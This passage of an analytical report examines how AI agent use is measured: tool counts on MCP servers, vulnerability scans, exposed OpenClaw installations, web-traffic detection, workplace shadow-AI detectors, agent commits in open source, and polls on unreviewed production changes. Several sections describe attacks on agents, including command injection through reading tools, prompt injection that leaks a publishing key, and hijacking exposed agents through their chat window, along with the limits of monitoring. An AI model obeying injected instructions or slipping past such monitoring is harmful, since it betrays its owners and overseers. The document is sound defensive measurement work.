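This probably exaggerates the share of software work. Stein puts IT tools at 90% of downloads from NPM and PyPI, but at 80% of use on Smithery, which counts uses of servers, including remotely hosted ones. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 65% or 75% for Smithery, depending on how uses are counted.) Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. These sources cover different people, so the gaps don't measure the error exactly, but Smithery and Anthropic's sample both show a lower share than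 the downloads do.

Downloads are a particularly rough guide to the balance between reading and acting. NPM and PyPI record the installation of a whole server, not the use of each tool on it, so Stein assumes that one installation equals one use of every tool on the server. Suppose server A has one action tool and nine reading tools, server B has a single action tool, and each has 100 installs. Stein's method gives:

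server A: 100 uses of action tools and 900 uses of reading tools

server B: 100 uses of action tools

action share = 200 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 18%

Now suppose that agents make 100 calls to each server, and that half of the calls to A are actions:

action share = (50 + 100) ÷ 200 = 75%

The method can also overstate the share of actions. If a server has nine action tools and one reading tool, but agents use the reading tool for 90% of their calls, the method gives an action share of 90% when the true share is 10%. So the 65% in Stein's data could be well above or below the true share. The increase over time is more informative than the level, provided people's use of each server hasn't changed much.

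The geographical figures have similar limits. Stein's summary puts about 50% of tool use in the United States, and a table gives 49.7%, but the conclusion gives 57% without explaining the difference. The chart behind the country shares uses PyPI downloads up to October 2025 for just 528 servers with action tools. Stein located these downloads by the internet address of the machine that installed the server, so if a Brazilian company ran its agents in a data centre in Virginia, its downloads would count as American.

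### Weaknesses in public servers

Labels like "perception" describe what a tool is meant to do, but a flaw in its code can let it do much more. For example, a tool might show the first few lines of a file by pasting the file's name into a command that the computer runs. An attacker could then hide an instruction in an email for the agent to open a file whose "name" is *notes.txt* followed by a command to delete everything in the folder, and the computer would run both parts. This attack, called command injection, lets an attacker use a perception tool to take actions.

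Several research groups looked for flaws in public MCP servers in 2026. Most used static analysis, in which software searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars each. It found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%), and 15,962 in total. The most common was missing authorisation (30%), where the code acts on a request without checking that the caller is allowed to make it. Exposure of sensitive information (16%) and missing authentication (15%) came next.

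These are suspected weaknesses, and the paper doesn't report how many were false alarms. Some real weaknesses may also be harmless in practice. For example, a server that only its owner's laptop can reach has less need to check who is connecting than one on the open internet.

Kumar and colleagues also placed 66% of the servers with weaknesses in the "High" or "Very High" risk bands. But they rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest 100, then divided that range into five bands. Even a set of very safe servers would have one in the top band, so the bands are useful for deciding which servers to fix first but don't show how dangerous any of them are.

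Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, did measure false alarms. This study scanned 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and found at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of them. Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real. The rate varied a lot by type. Of 42 suspected command injections, just seven were real. Kraishan used these rates to correct the results:

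corrected share = observed share × share of findings that are real

For servers that accept connections without authentication, the corrected share is 9.57% × 0.71 ≈ 6.8%. Across all high-severity types, it is about 7.6%. One person did all the checking, so someone else might have reached somewhat different figures.

The 86% and 7.6% figures can both be right because they measure different things. Kumar and colleagues counted weaknesses of any severity in popular projects, while Kraishan's figure covers only serious problems in a much broader population. Kraishan's scanner still flagged only 15.2% of servers when counting every severity, before any correction. This may be partly because it read at most 40 files per project. Kraishan also found that servers with more code were more likely to have a serious finding, and that popularity gave only weak protection.

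Confirmed flaws are much rarer than suspected ones. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 records from the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities and found that 24 concerned MCP, most of them rated critical or high. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also searched projects' own security notices and bug reports, and found 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. These are minimum figures, because a flaw enters such records only after someone finds and reports it. Kumar and colleagues noticed that some projects lacked the standard file explaining how to report a vulnerability.

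Researchers can also test running servers. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) probed 414 servers reachable from the internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including ways to read files and databases that should have been restricted.

Thirteen servers account for almost four-fifths of NPM downloads, so one flaw in a popular server could matter more than thousands of flaws in servers that nobody runs.

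### Servers that change after installation

A security check also goes out of date when a server changes. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed what they advertised. In 40.6%, at least one change left all the identifying names the same. Many of these changes may be harmless, since even a reworded description counts as a change.

A more worrying group of 370 servers kept their names but began sending users' requests to a different host. Most of their owners may have moved to another hosting company. But an attacker who took over a trusted server could also redirect requests this way, and MCP wouldn't alert people who had already installed the server.

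The registry doesn't store definitions of individual tools, so Kraishan couldn't see whether any reading tools had become action tools. Stein's data can't show this either, because they contain only one version of each server's description.

### Browsers and shells

Counting tools works best when each tool does one thing. The purpose and danger of a tool called "send cryptocurrency" are obvious, but a tool called "click" could buy a train ticket, delete a mailbox or close a pop-up. A shell is just as hard to classify, because it runs whatever commands the agent types.

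General tools can make agents more powerful while making the tool count smaller. Suppose a company replaces ten narrow tools, such as those for its calendar and invoices, with one browser tool. The count falls to one, but the agent can now use any website where it is logged in. If it pays a supplier through the bank's website, it won't be counted among agents with payment tools. In Stein's data, servers that could take actions made up 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers, so tool counts miss a lot of potentially harmful activity.

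The count also misses some of the most powerful tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code have a built-in shell, so they can change files and run programs without an MCP server. They can also write a small program for a single job and never publish it. Stein expects tool monitoring to stop being useful if agents routinely build their own tools as needed.

Stein suggests instead tracking published skills, which are ready-made instructions like those that Codex users share. A skill for filing tax returns through a browser reveals much more about the agent's work than the browser tool does. But this approach would miss the same instructions typed into a private chat.

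General tools also make permissions harder to set. An owner who doesn't want an agent to move money can leave out a payment tool, but an agent with a browser may still be able to make payments on websites. Removing the browser would also stop the agent from doing its legitimate work, so the owner has to control what it does on each site or approve its actions one at a time.

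## Observing agents from outside, on networks and machines

Published tools show what agents could do, but not how many agents are running. Outsiders can look for running agents on the open internet, in the traffic that reaches websites, and on the computers of an organisation's staff. These methods don't depend on the agents' makers. They mostly show that an agent exists or that strangers can reach it, and much less often show what it is doing.

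### How a personal agent ended up on the open internet

Internet scans have produced the largest and least consistent numbers. Most of the attention has gone to OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot in late January 2026 and, within days, OpenClaw, as interest surged. By March 3, OpenClaw was the most-starred software project on GitHub, with 250,829 stars, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that classifies agent platforms.

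OpenClaw can do most of what its owner can do on the machine. It runs shell commands, reads and changes files, controls its own copy of the Chrome browser and connects to over twenty messaging services (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*). On phones and Macs it can also use the camera, record the screen and look up the device's location. Li and colleagues add that it usually has the full privileges of the owner's account, stores passwords and API keys in unencrypted files, and has no default limit on the number of steps it takes. It also keeps a long-term memory of past conversations and the user's preferences (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*), so an intruder may find months of private history.

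By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many owners wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* explains how they allowed outside connections. Its author, Cruz, works for Bitsight, which sells monitoring of companies' exposure on the internet. The "LAN" setup option makes OpenClaw listen on all of the machine's network connections, which on a rented server can include the public internet. An error message then warns that the connection isn't secure, but the owner can turn off the check that triggers it with a single setting. The owner still has to set a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as one.

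Other owners run a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside requests and passes them to OpenClaw on the same machine. OpenClaw then treats every request as local, so a stranger may get in without a password. Versions released before the final name change could run with no authentication at all, and Cruz found that people were still installing Moltbot after OpenClaw had replaced it.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages for such installations in January. The researcher obtained credentials for connected applications from OpenClaw's configuration file. The researcher also got the agent to use its skills by typing requests into the chat window, which led to full administrative control of the container (the walled-off part of the machine where the agent ran).

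### Tracing the half a million

To count exposed copies, a scanner tries to connect to a huge number of internet addresses, usually on the software's default port (a numbered entry point), which is 18789 for OpenClaw. It then checks each reply for a known feature of the software, such as the title of its control page, and counts the matches.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports one of the first counts. Censys, which scans the internet and sells access to the results, searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" and found 21,639 on January 31, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. The search left out the name OpenClaw, which was a day or two old, so it may have missed the newest copies.

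Two later figures are often repeated. Li and colleagues write that live checks in late March found approximately "500,000+" internet-facing copies, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known flaws. Both also appear in a table by the technology news site VentureBeat, which gives their sources.

The figure of half a million comes from an interview on March 24, in which Etay Maor of Cato Networks, a company that sells network security, looked up OpenClaw on Censys and read out "almost half a million". VentureBeat's table lists this as "~500,000". The article doesn't give his search terms, so nobody can repeat the search.

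A week later, the security blog CyberDesserts searched the same database and found only 63,070 copies. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) does include the search terms, which covered four ports and required Censys to have seen each copy since March 30. It is much more likely that the two searches differed than that seven out of eight exposed copies disappeared in a week. For example, a search with no date limit could include machines that had gone offline, and a loose search for the name could match pages that only mention OpenClaw. The 63,070 figure is better because others can check it, though it leaves out copies behind a proxy on an ordinary web port.

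The figure of 15,000 exploitable copies comes from a different company and an earlier month. VentureBeat credits SecurityScorecard, which sells security ratings, with a figure of 15,200. A summary by HEAL Security dates this figure to February and gives the total as 42,900 internet addresses. The two numbers appear to belong together, because 15,200 is 35.4% of 42,900 and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the same percentage for vulnerable copies. Comparing 15,200 with half a million would wrongly suggest that about 3% of exposed copies were exploitable, when the scan behind the figure found that more than a third were.

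Even that share depends on what counts as vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts it at 63%, also from SecurityScorecard's data. According to the IT company Conscia, the researcher Maor Dayan found 42,665 exposed copies and actively verified the weakness in 5,194, or 12%. A scanner can guess that a copy is vulnerable from its version number, but verifying it takes some kind of test. The 12% is therefore a safer minimum, and the true share could be much higher.

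| Date in 2026 | Reported by | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | Control pages with either of the two older names | 21,639 |
| January 27 to February 8 | Cruz | Distinct copies across daily scans of port 18789 | Over 30,000 |
| February, first 24 hours of scanning | Infosecurity Magazine, from SecurityScorecard | Copies, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
| February peak | CyberDesserts, from SecurityScorecard | Copies | 135,000 |
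| March 24 | VentureBeat, from Maor | Censys search with unknown terms | "Almost half a million" |
| March 31 | CyberDesserts | Censys search, four ports, recently seen | 63,070 |

CyberDesserts compares the last figure with the February peak and concludes that exposure fell by 53% as owners reacted to warnings. That may be true, but the two figures come from different companies' scans, and Maor reported that the number roughly doubled in the third week of March. Repeating the same published search on the same database every week would show whether exposure rose or fell. Almost everyone who produced these counts also sells scanning or protection, which is a reason to prefer figures with a published method.

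Cruz recounts that a map of OpenClaw's supposed worldwide distribution circulated widely in the first days, until it turned out to show terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### Duplicates, decoys and idle copies

The first 40,214 copies SecurityScorecard counted were at 28,663 addresses, an average of 1.4 per address. Some people may run several copies on one machine. A scanner may also count a single copy twice if it answers on more than one port.

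Adding up daily scans inflates the total in another way. Suppose 10,000 copies are online every day, but each day 1,000 shut down and 1,000 new ones start. Thirteen daily scans would find 10,000 + 12 × 1,000 = 22,000 distinct copies, although no more than 10,000 were ever online together. A copy whose address changes overnight can also be counted again as a new one. The 30,000 in Cruz's study is a cumulative total, not the number of copies online on any single day.

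Such turnover is common among new AI software. Padilla found that 41.6% of 464 confirmed MCP servers were gone three days later, and takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review. Some may only have been offline for maintenance, but a list of servers still goes out of date within days.

Some apparent copies are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A good decoy sends back the same page as a real installation, so a scanner will count it. Censys, Cruz and CyberDesserts don't estimate how many decoys their totals include. A team that put a decoy on OpenClaw's default port saw the first probes within minutes. Some of the attackers tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the AI and attacked the software that controls it. On March 31, the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded 9,993 addresses probing that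 port and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, though other software uses the port too.

Idle copies are harder to deal with, because whether to count them depends on the purpose of the count. Maor complains of "ghost agents" that firms try out, lose interest in and leave running with their passwords in place. These agents do no work, so they add nothing to a measure of how much people use agents. But an attacker who finds one can give it instructions, and its passwords still work.

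Scans also miss most of the agents that owners have set up carefully. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) warns that scan databases may not capture MCP servers behind firewalls, on private networks or behind content-delivery networks (shared systems that relay traffic for many websites). Scans for OpenClaw have the same problem. Censys notes that many owners reportedly use a Cloudflare service that gives them remote access without a public port, and that nobody has published how many. Li and colleagues list over three million monthly active users for OpenClaw in late April. If that is even roughly right, most users never appeared in a scan, though it isn't clear how anyone could count users of software that runs on private machines.

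A copy of OpenClaw can be vulnerable even when it is not on the public internet. A serious flaw in older versions lets an attacker take over OpenClaw through its owner's browser when the owner clicks a malicious link, so Conscia warns that it also affects copies that accept only local connections. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), by a company that sells threat detection, found more than 17,500 copies with this flaw exposed to the internet on February 3. Its scan could not detect local copies with the flaw.

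### What a reply from a server can establish

A matching reply shows that the software is running and that a stranger can reach it, but not that the stranger can get in. Most of the copies that Censys found required a token, although a one-letter token offers little protection. Access is also a common theme in users' reports of security problems with OpenClaw, accounting for 35% of the weaknesses coded in *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026).

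Working out who owns a copy is also difficult. Cruz matched addresses to organisations and found the most copies in the technology sector, which includes hosting companies that rent servers to others. Other copies were at addresses belonging to healthcare, finance and government organisations. A copy on a hospital's network deserves investigation, but it could be an employee's weekend experiment or an assistant with access to patient records. About half of the copies CyberDesserts counted were on servers belonging to Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, but this doesn't show what the people renting those servers use OpenClaw for, or even which country they live in.

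CyberDesserts also found database software on thousands of the same machines. This finding is a better clue to possible losses than the number of copies, but the databases could be empty.

MCP servers reveal more, because the protocol lets a client request a list of a server's tools and doesn't require authentication. This let Padilla count 687 tools that offered a shell without access controls. Such a scan can show what a connected agent could do, but only the server's own records would show whether any agent has connected, and for what purpose.

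### Recognising agents in web traffic

Scans look for agents that wait for incoming connections. Many agents never do, but they visit websites, which can try to recognise them in four ways.

The simplest way to spot an agent is by the name a program sends with each request. A browser identifies itself as Chrome or Safari, and an agent can identify itself as an agent. These names are easy to count, but any program can send any name. An attacker can pretend to be a well-known agent to get past a filter, and an agent can pretend to be Chrome.

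An agent's IP address is harder to fake than its name. If an AI company publishes the IP addresses its agents browse from, a website can check that a request with the agent's name comes from one of them. This works for agents that run in the company's own data centres, but not for an agent on a user's laptop, which has the same IP address as every other device in the house.

Signed requests solve this problem for operators willing to take part. The operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, which the agent's software uses to sign each request. The website checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows who operates the agent, wherever it runs. It doesn't show what the user wanted, and an agent compromised by a prompt injection still produces valid signatures.

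For everything else, a website has to rely on behaviour, such as the speed of clicks, the movement of the mouse or the order in which a visitor opens pages. This can catch agents that hide, but it also misses some agents and mistakes some people for agents.

An agent that drives an ordinary browser gets past most of these checks. OpenClaw uses a real copy of Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet is a browser that people also use by hand. When either runs on a home computer, its requests can carry a normal browser's name and come from a household IP address and an account the owner has already logged in to. Only behaviour might distinguish the agent from its owner, and the two may take turns within one visit.

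These gaps can change a reported share of traffic a lot. In an invented example, a shop's website receives a million requests a day, of which agents make 50,000, or 5%. Only 10,000 of these requests carry an agent's name, so counting names gives a share of 1%. The shop then buys a behavioural detector that catches 60% of the other 40,000 agent requests and wrongly flags 2% of the 950,000 requests that don't come from agents:

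flagged requests = 10,000 + 24,000 + 19,000 = 53,000, or 5.3%

The total is nearly right only because two kinds of error happen to offset each other. More than a third of the flagged requests didn't come from agents, and 16,000 agent requests weren't flagged.

A share of requests also can't be read as a share of visitors. Some reports on "AI traffic" include crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or model training rather than carrying out a task for a user. Much of the published data comes from companies that sell bot detection. They see only their customers' websites, which probably attract more bots than most, and they have a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Their percentages are useful only if they explain which of the four methods they used and whether they counted crawlers.

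Unlike internet scans, web traffic shows site operators what happened on their own pages. A shop can see that an agent bought a pair of shoes, but not that the agent was supposed to buy a different pair or had read a malicious email a minute earlier.

### Unapproved agents on workplace computers

Employers can inspect work machines directly, and they have reason to, because staff often use AI without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

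VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike's monitoring software has detected over 1,800 AI applications on its customers' computers, with around 160 million separate installations or uses. But CrowdStrike sells this monitoring, and its total includes plain chatbots. Another vendor counted MCP servers, which are a closer measure of agents, and found at least one in 50.8% of the nearly 10,000 developers' environments it examined. Developers are the most likely people to have one, so the figure can't be generalized to office workers.

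An agent can leave traces on a laptop. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep configuration files in the user's folders, and these list the MCP servers that the agent may use. OpenClaw has its own folder. The files often remain after the owner stops using the agent, so they are evidence that it was installed but not that it is still in use.

A running agent also produces a process tree, the record of which program started which. A coding agent might start an MCP server and a shell, and the shell might start other programs. Canale and Soulis argue that a detector can't identify agents just by flagging programs that keep a connection to an outside service and run commands, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. For example, an administrator's script that contacts a company server and then runs commands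 looks just like an agent. To tell them apart, the detector has to know which service the program is connected to.

Their open-source program for Windows, Agent Detector, therefore combines both kinds of evidence. It checks for programs that connect to known AI services, using a catalogue of 184 entries, and for shells those programs start. It also checks configuration files, installed software and Windows' records of what has run, with signatures for 39 tools. It runs every hour, never reads the content of anyone's work and doesn't block anything. If it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge.

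Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 agents they had built for the purpose, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, and ran everything five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged every behavioural twin. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs.

This is good evidence for the argument about twins, but weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a company. The same researchers wrote the detector and the test agents, and they say the test is too small to rank detectors. False alarms are the biggest unknown. If 10,000 laptops each run eight scans a day, one false alarm per 1,000 scans would add up to 80 a day. Nine harmless workloads are far too few to measure an error rate that low.

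Timing causes most of the misses. Before a program connects to an AI service, Windows looks up the IP address for the service's name and temporarily stores both. Many services share addresses with unrelated websites through a content-delivery network, so the address alone doesn't identify them. Once Windows deletes the stored name, after one to five minutes in the tests, the detector can no longer identify the service.

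An agent that worked on and off appeared in only about one scan in three. If each scan has an independent one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, eight scans have about a 96% chance (1 − (2/3)⁸) of finding it at least once. This estimate applies to an agent that is active at random times all day, but not to a script that runs for two minutes at 9:05 every morning if the scans always start on the hour.

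The detector also misses agents that run inside Windows' built-in Linux system and agents that reach a model through a relay with an unfamiliar name. If an agent edits files or sends web requests from within its own process, it starts no shell, so the detector can find it only through other evidence. The tested version ignored configuration files stored inside individual projects. Agents that run in the cloud, such as GitHub's cloud coding agent, leave no evidence on the laptop.

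Monitoring the company network instead wouldn't close these gaps. A network monitor can detect an encrypted connection but can't identify the program that opened it, and it detects nothing if the laptop is at home or the model runs on the laptop.

Agent Detector never reads content, so an employer can learn that a coding agent ran a shell on a certain laptop at ten o'clock, but not whether the shell ran a test or deleted a folder. Recording every command would show which, but it would considerably reduce the staff's privacy.

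## Agents that change code, servers and access rights

Researchers can count some of the code changes that agents make without help from employers or AI companies, because public software projects keep a permanent record of every change and many coding agents put their names on theirs. Software engineering is a large part of what agents do, making up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Agents also run servers and handle security alerts, but mostly inside companies, and much of the evidence about that work comes from polls by firms that sell related products.

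### Finding agents in public code

Programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository. Each saved set of changes is a commit, with an author, a date and a message. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the project. If the project's maintainers accept it, they merge the commits.

An agent can leave several kinds of trace in a code project. It may commit under its own bot account, or add a line to the end of the commit message, called a trailer, that names it as co-author. The project may also contain a configuration file for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, which gives instructions to Claude Code.

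Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of 63 agents in 128,018 GitHub projects. Each project was recently active and had at least ten stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, criteria that exclude most of GitHub. By February 21, 2026, 15,467 projects had agent files or a setting that mentioned them. Another 12,951 had no such files but had commits or pull requests with signs of an agent. Together these make up 22.2% of the sample. The researchers checked 399 flagged commits by hand and found eight clear errors.

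They also estimated how many projects use agents without leaving any trace. Among projects with agent files, only 61.03% also had visible agent commits. If projects without files leave traces in their commits equally often, then:

adopters without files = 12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

all adopters = (15,467 + 21,220) ÷ 128,018 ≈ 28.7%

The assumption could make the estimate too low or too high. Developers who keep agent files out of a repository may also turn off the trailers, which would make the true share higher than the estimate. Other projects may have an agent file but no longer use the agent, which would lower the 61% and make the estimate too high.

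A project counts as an adopter even if an agent helped with only one commit. Robbes and colleagues also measured how much projects relied on agents, looking at projects with agent files and at least ten commits since adoption. More than a fifth of commits showed signs of an agent in 17.6% of these projects, and none did in 26.7%.

Adoption was higher in projects with many contributors. Among the tenth of projects with the most contributors, 17.9% had agent files, compared with 9.7% of the tenth with the fewest. Projects with many contributors probably tend to have more users too, so a flaw in one of them could affect more people.

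### Commits and pull requests give different answers

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched over 180 million repositories. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 28,154 commits from Claude Code's bot account. Adding commits with a Claude trailer or a similar message raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many.

They then compared their results with AIDev, other researchers' dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories.

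| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The pull request data ends in July 2025, a few months before the commit data, but that can't explain gaps this large. Maintainers often squash a pull request from Codex or Cursor into a single new commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly, without a pull request. As a result, Claude Code looks almost unused in a count of pull requests, as Codex does in a count of commits.

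Counting commits instead of pull requests also changes what agents appear to do. New features make up 45% of the Devin pull requests that could be sorted by type, but only 21% of its commits. Bug fixes make up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits.

Even the combined count misses a lot of agents' work. Claude Code has a setting that removes its name from commits, and some developers commit agent-written code themselves. Copilot's configuration file appeared in 92,276 projects in December 2024, yet Copilot left traces in under 0.5% of commits. None of these studies covers companies' private repositories. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that a GitHub search in October 2025 matched about 2.7 million commits with Anthropic's address, three times the total from Khosravani and Mockus. GitHub's counts are approximate and may include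 copies of the same project.

False matches inflate the count. Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of the commits they had identified by message and found that 75% were correct in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data. The samples covered several agents, so the error rate for Claude Code could differ. Even if a quarter of the 850,157 commits were mistakes, about 640,000 would remain, and searching for the bot account alone would still miss most of them.

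Agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by ordinary bots. These figures cover only projects with at least one agent commit in the period, so the share across all open-source software must be lower.

### Whether anyone reviews the code

Pull requests give maintainers a chance to stop bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed agent pull requests from projects in the AIDev dataset that had at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 6,774 (61%). *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study that found a 46% rejection rate for agents' proposed fixes in the same dataset.

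Maintainers also accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, according to research that *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises. In one comparison, this held even when the human and Claude Code pull requests came from the same authors and projects.

Maintainers reject agents' pull requests for many reasons, such as duplicating other work, so a rejection does not necessarily show that they examined the code carefully. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents. Characteristics of the submitter affected merging most for both groups, so maintainers may be judging the submitter as much as the code.

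Estimates of how often a person reviews the code vary widely. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, only 1,249 of the 11,048 pull requests (11%) had no human comments. The second paper covers more popular projects and counts any human comment, not just formal reviews. Written records also don't reliably show whether someone read the code, since a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without writing anything, or comment without reading it.

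Direct commits may get no review. The developer may have checked the code on screen first, but the repository doesn't record this.

The share of agents' commits that developers later revert, or undo, is a rough measure of code quality. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, an open-source agent, the rate was 1.38%, against 1.03% for people. Agents' code therefore doesn't seem to break much more often than people's. But the revert rate is a weak measure of security, because a program with a hidden flaw can work normally until someone attacks it.

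### How a flaw reaches other people's systems

Maintainers publish their code as packages, often through NPM or PyPI, and other developers download these packages when they build or update their own programs. Suppose an agent adds a flaw to a package that 2,000 programs use, and half of them install new versions automatically every night. By morning, 1,000 programs contain the flaw. The maintainer can undo the commit in a minute, but that doesn't remove the flaw from those programs, and their owners may not know that an agent wrote any of the code.

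Khosravani and Mockus want commits to carry a standard label for AI involvement, so that people who use a package can find out where its code came from. This would help if one agent turned out to make the same mistake in many projects. It wouldn't stop an attacker, who could leave the label off.

Agents can also run inside a build pipeline, the software that many projects use to test each change, package the code and sometimes publish it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* counted about 5,400 GitHub workflow files for Claude in October 2025. A workflow file specifies what GitHub runs automatically, for example when someone opens a pull request.

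The count doesn't show what these agents can read or change. An agent that only comments on pull requests can do little damage, but one that reads pull requests from strangers and can access the package's publishing key is much more dangerous. If a prompt injection makes it reveal the key, the attacker can publish a malicious version without review.

### Agents that run live systems

An agent that handles outages needs to read logs and settings but doesn't have to change anything. The outage agent in the interviews by Pan and colleagues proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes RCACopilot, a system at Microsoft that gathers information about an incident, predicts the type of cause and explains its reasoning. A wrong explanation wastes engineers' time, but it can't take a server offline unless someone acts on it.

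Other agents make the changes themselves. Restarting a server or restoring an earlier version of a program is usually easy to undo, but deleting a database often isn't.

Polls suggest that agents are common in operations, but mostly don't separate agents that diagnose from agents that act:

| Poll | What the figure covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026, 228 IT and security professionals | Organisations with agents for infrastructure and IT operations | 41% |
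| Dynatrace | Respondents who use agents in IT operations and system monitoring | 70% |
| Caylent, 200 leaders at firms with at least 1,000 employees | Firms piloting, deploying or evaluating automated incident response | 60.5% |
| Caylent, same poll | Firms that run agents autonomously in production | 59.5% |

Aembit, which sells access management for software, commissioned the first poll, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports the results. The 70% figure comes from Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, and appears in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026). Dynatrace's *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* gives 72% for a slightly different category.

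In *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), from the cloud services vendor Caylent, all 200 leaders polled reported working with agents in some form. The poll evidently didn't reach firms that have no interest in agents, so its figures aren't representative of large firms in general. The 60.5% figure also includes firms that are only evaluating a product.

In Dynatrace's survey, people verify more than two-thirds of agents' decisions, while Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. These figures can both be true because the first is a share of decisions and the second is a share of organisations. For example, a firm whose staff approve 90 of every 100 decisions still lets agents act without sign-off in the other ten.

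### A 19-point fall in one month

VentureBeat asks whether firms let agents make changes to live systems when automated tests approve them and no person reviews them. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents in August either allowed some such changes or were working towards it within a year, compared with 75% in July.

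Both percentages leave out organisations without autonomous agents. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 had such agents:

| Answer in August | All 140 respondents | Those with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Will keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
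| No autonomous agents | 16% | n/a |

The 56% therefore combines firms' current practice with their plans. About 38 of the 140 respondents already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for low-risk agents or changes.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026) gives the size of the July survey as 108. If 84% of those respondents also had autonomous agents, the July figure rests on about 91 answers. For random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be:

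1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 91 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 118) ≈ 13 points

The figure fell 19 points, but the samples weren't random. Each month, a different group of VentureBeat readers and panel members chose to take part.

One known difference between the July and August respondents doesn't explain the fall either. People with the final say over buying AI made up 53% of respondents in August, up from 44% in July. In both months they were more willing than average to go without human review, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Even among these buyers, the share willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%.

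The groups seem to have differed in other ways too. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and firms rarely adopt software that quickly. The August survey probably included more OpenAI customers, who may have different views on human review. The fall in willingness to skip review may be partly real, but these surveys can't establish how much.

Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports that 66% of the 157 respondents to the June survey allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. That figure appears to include firms without autonomous agents. The comparable August figure is 47%, so 66%, 75% and 56% do not form a consistent series for the three months.

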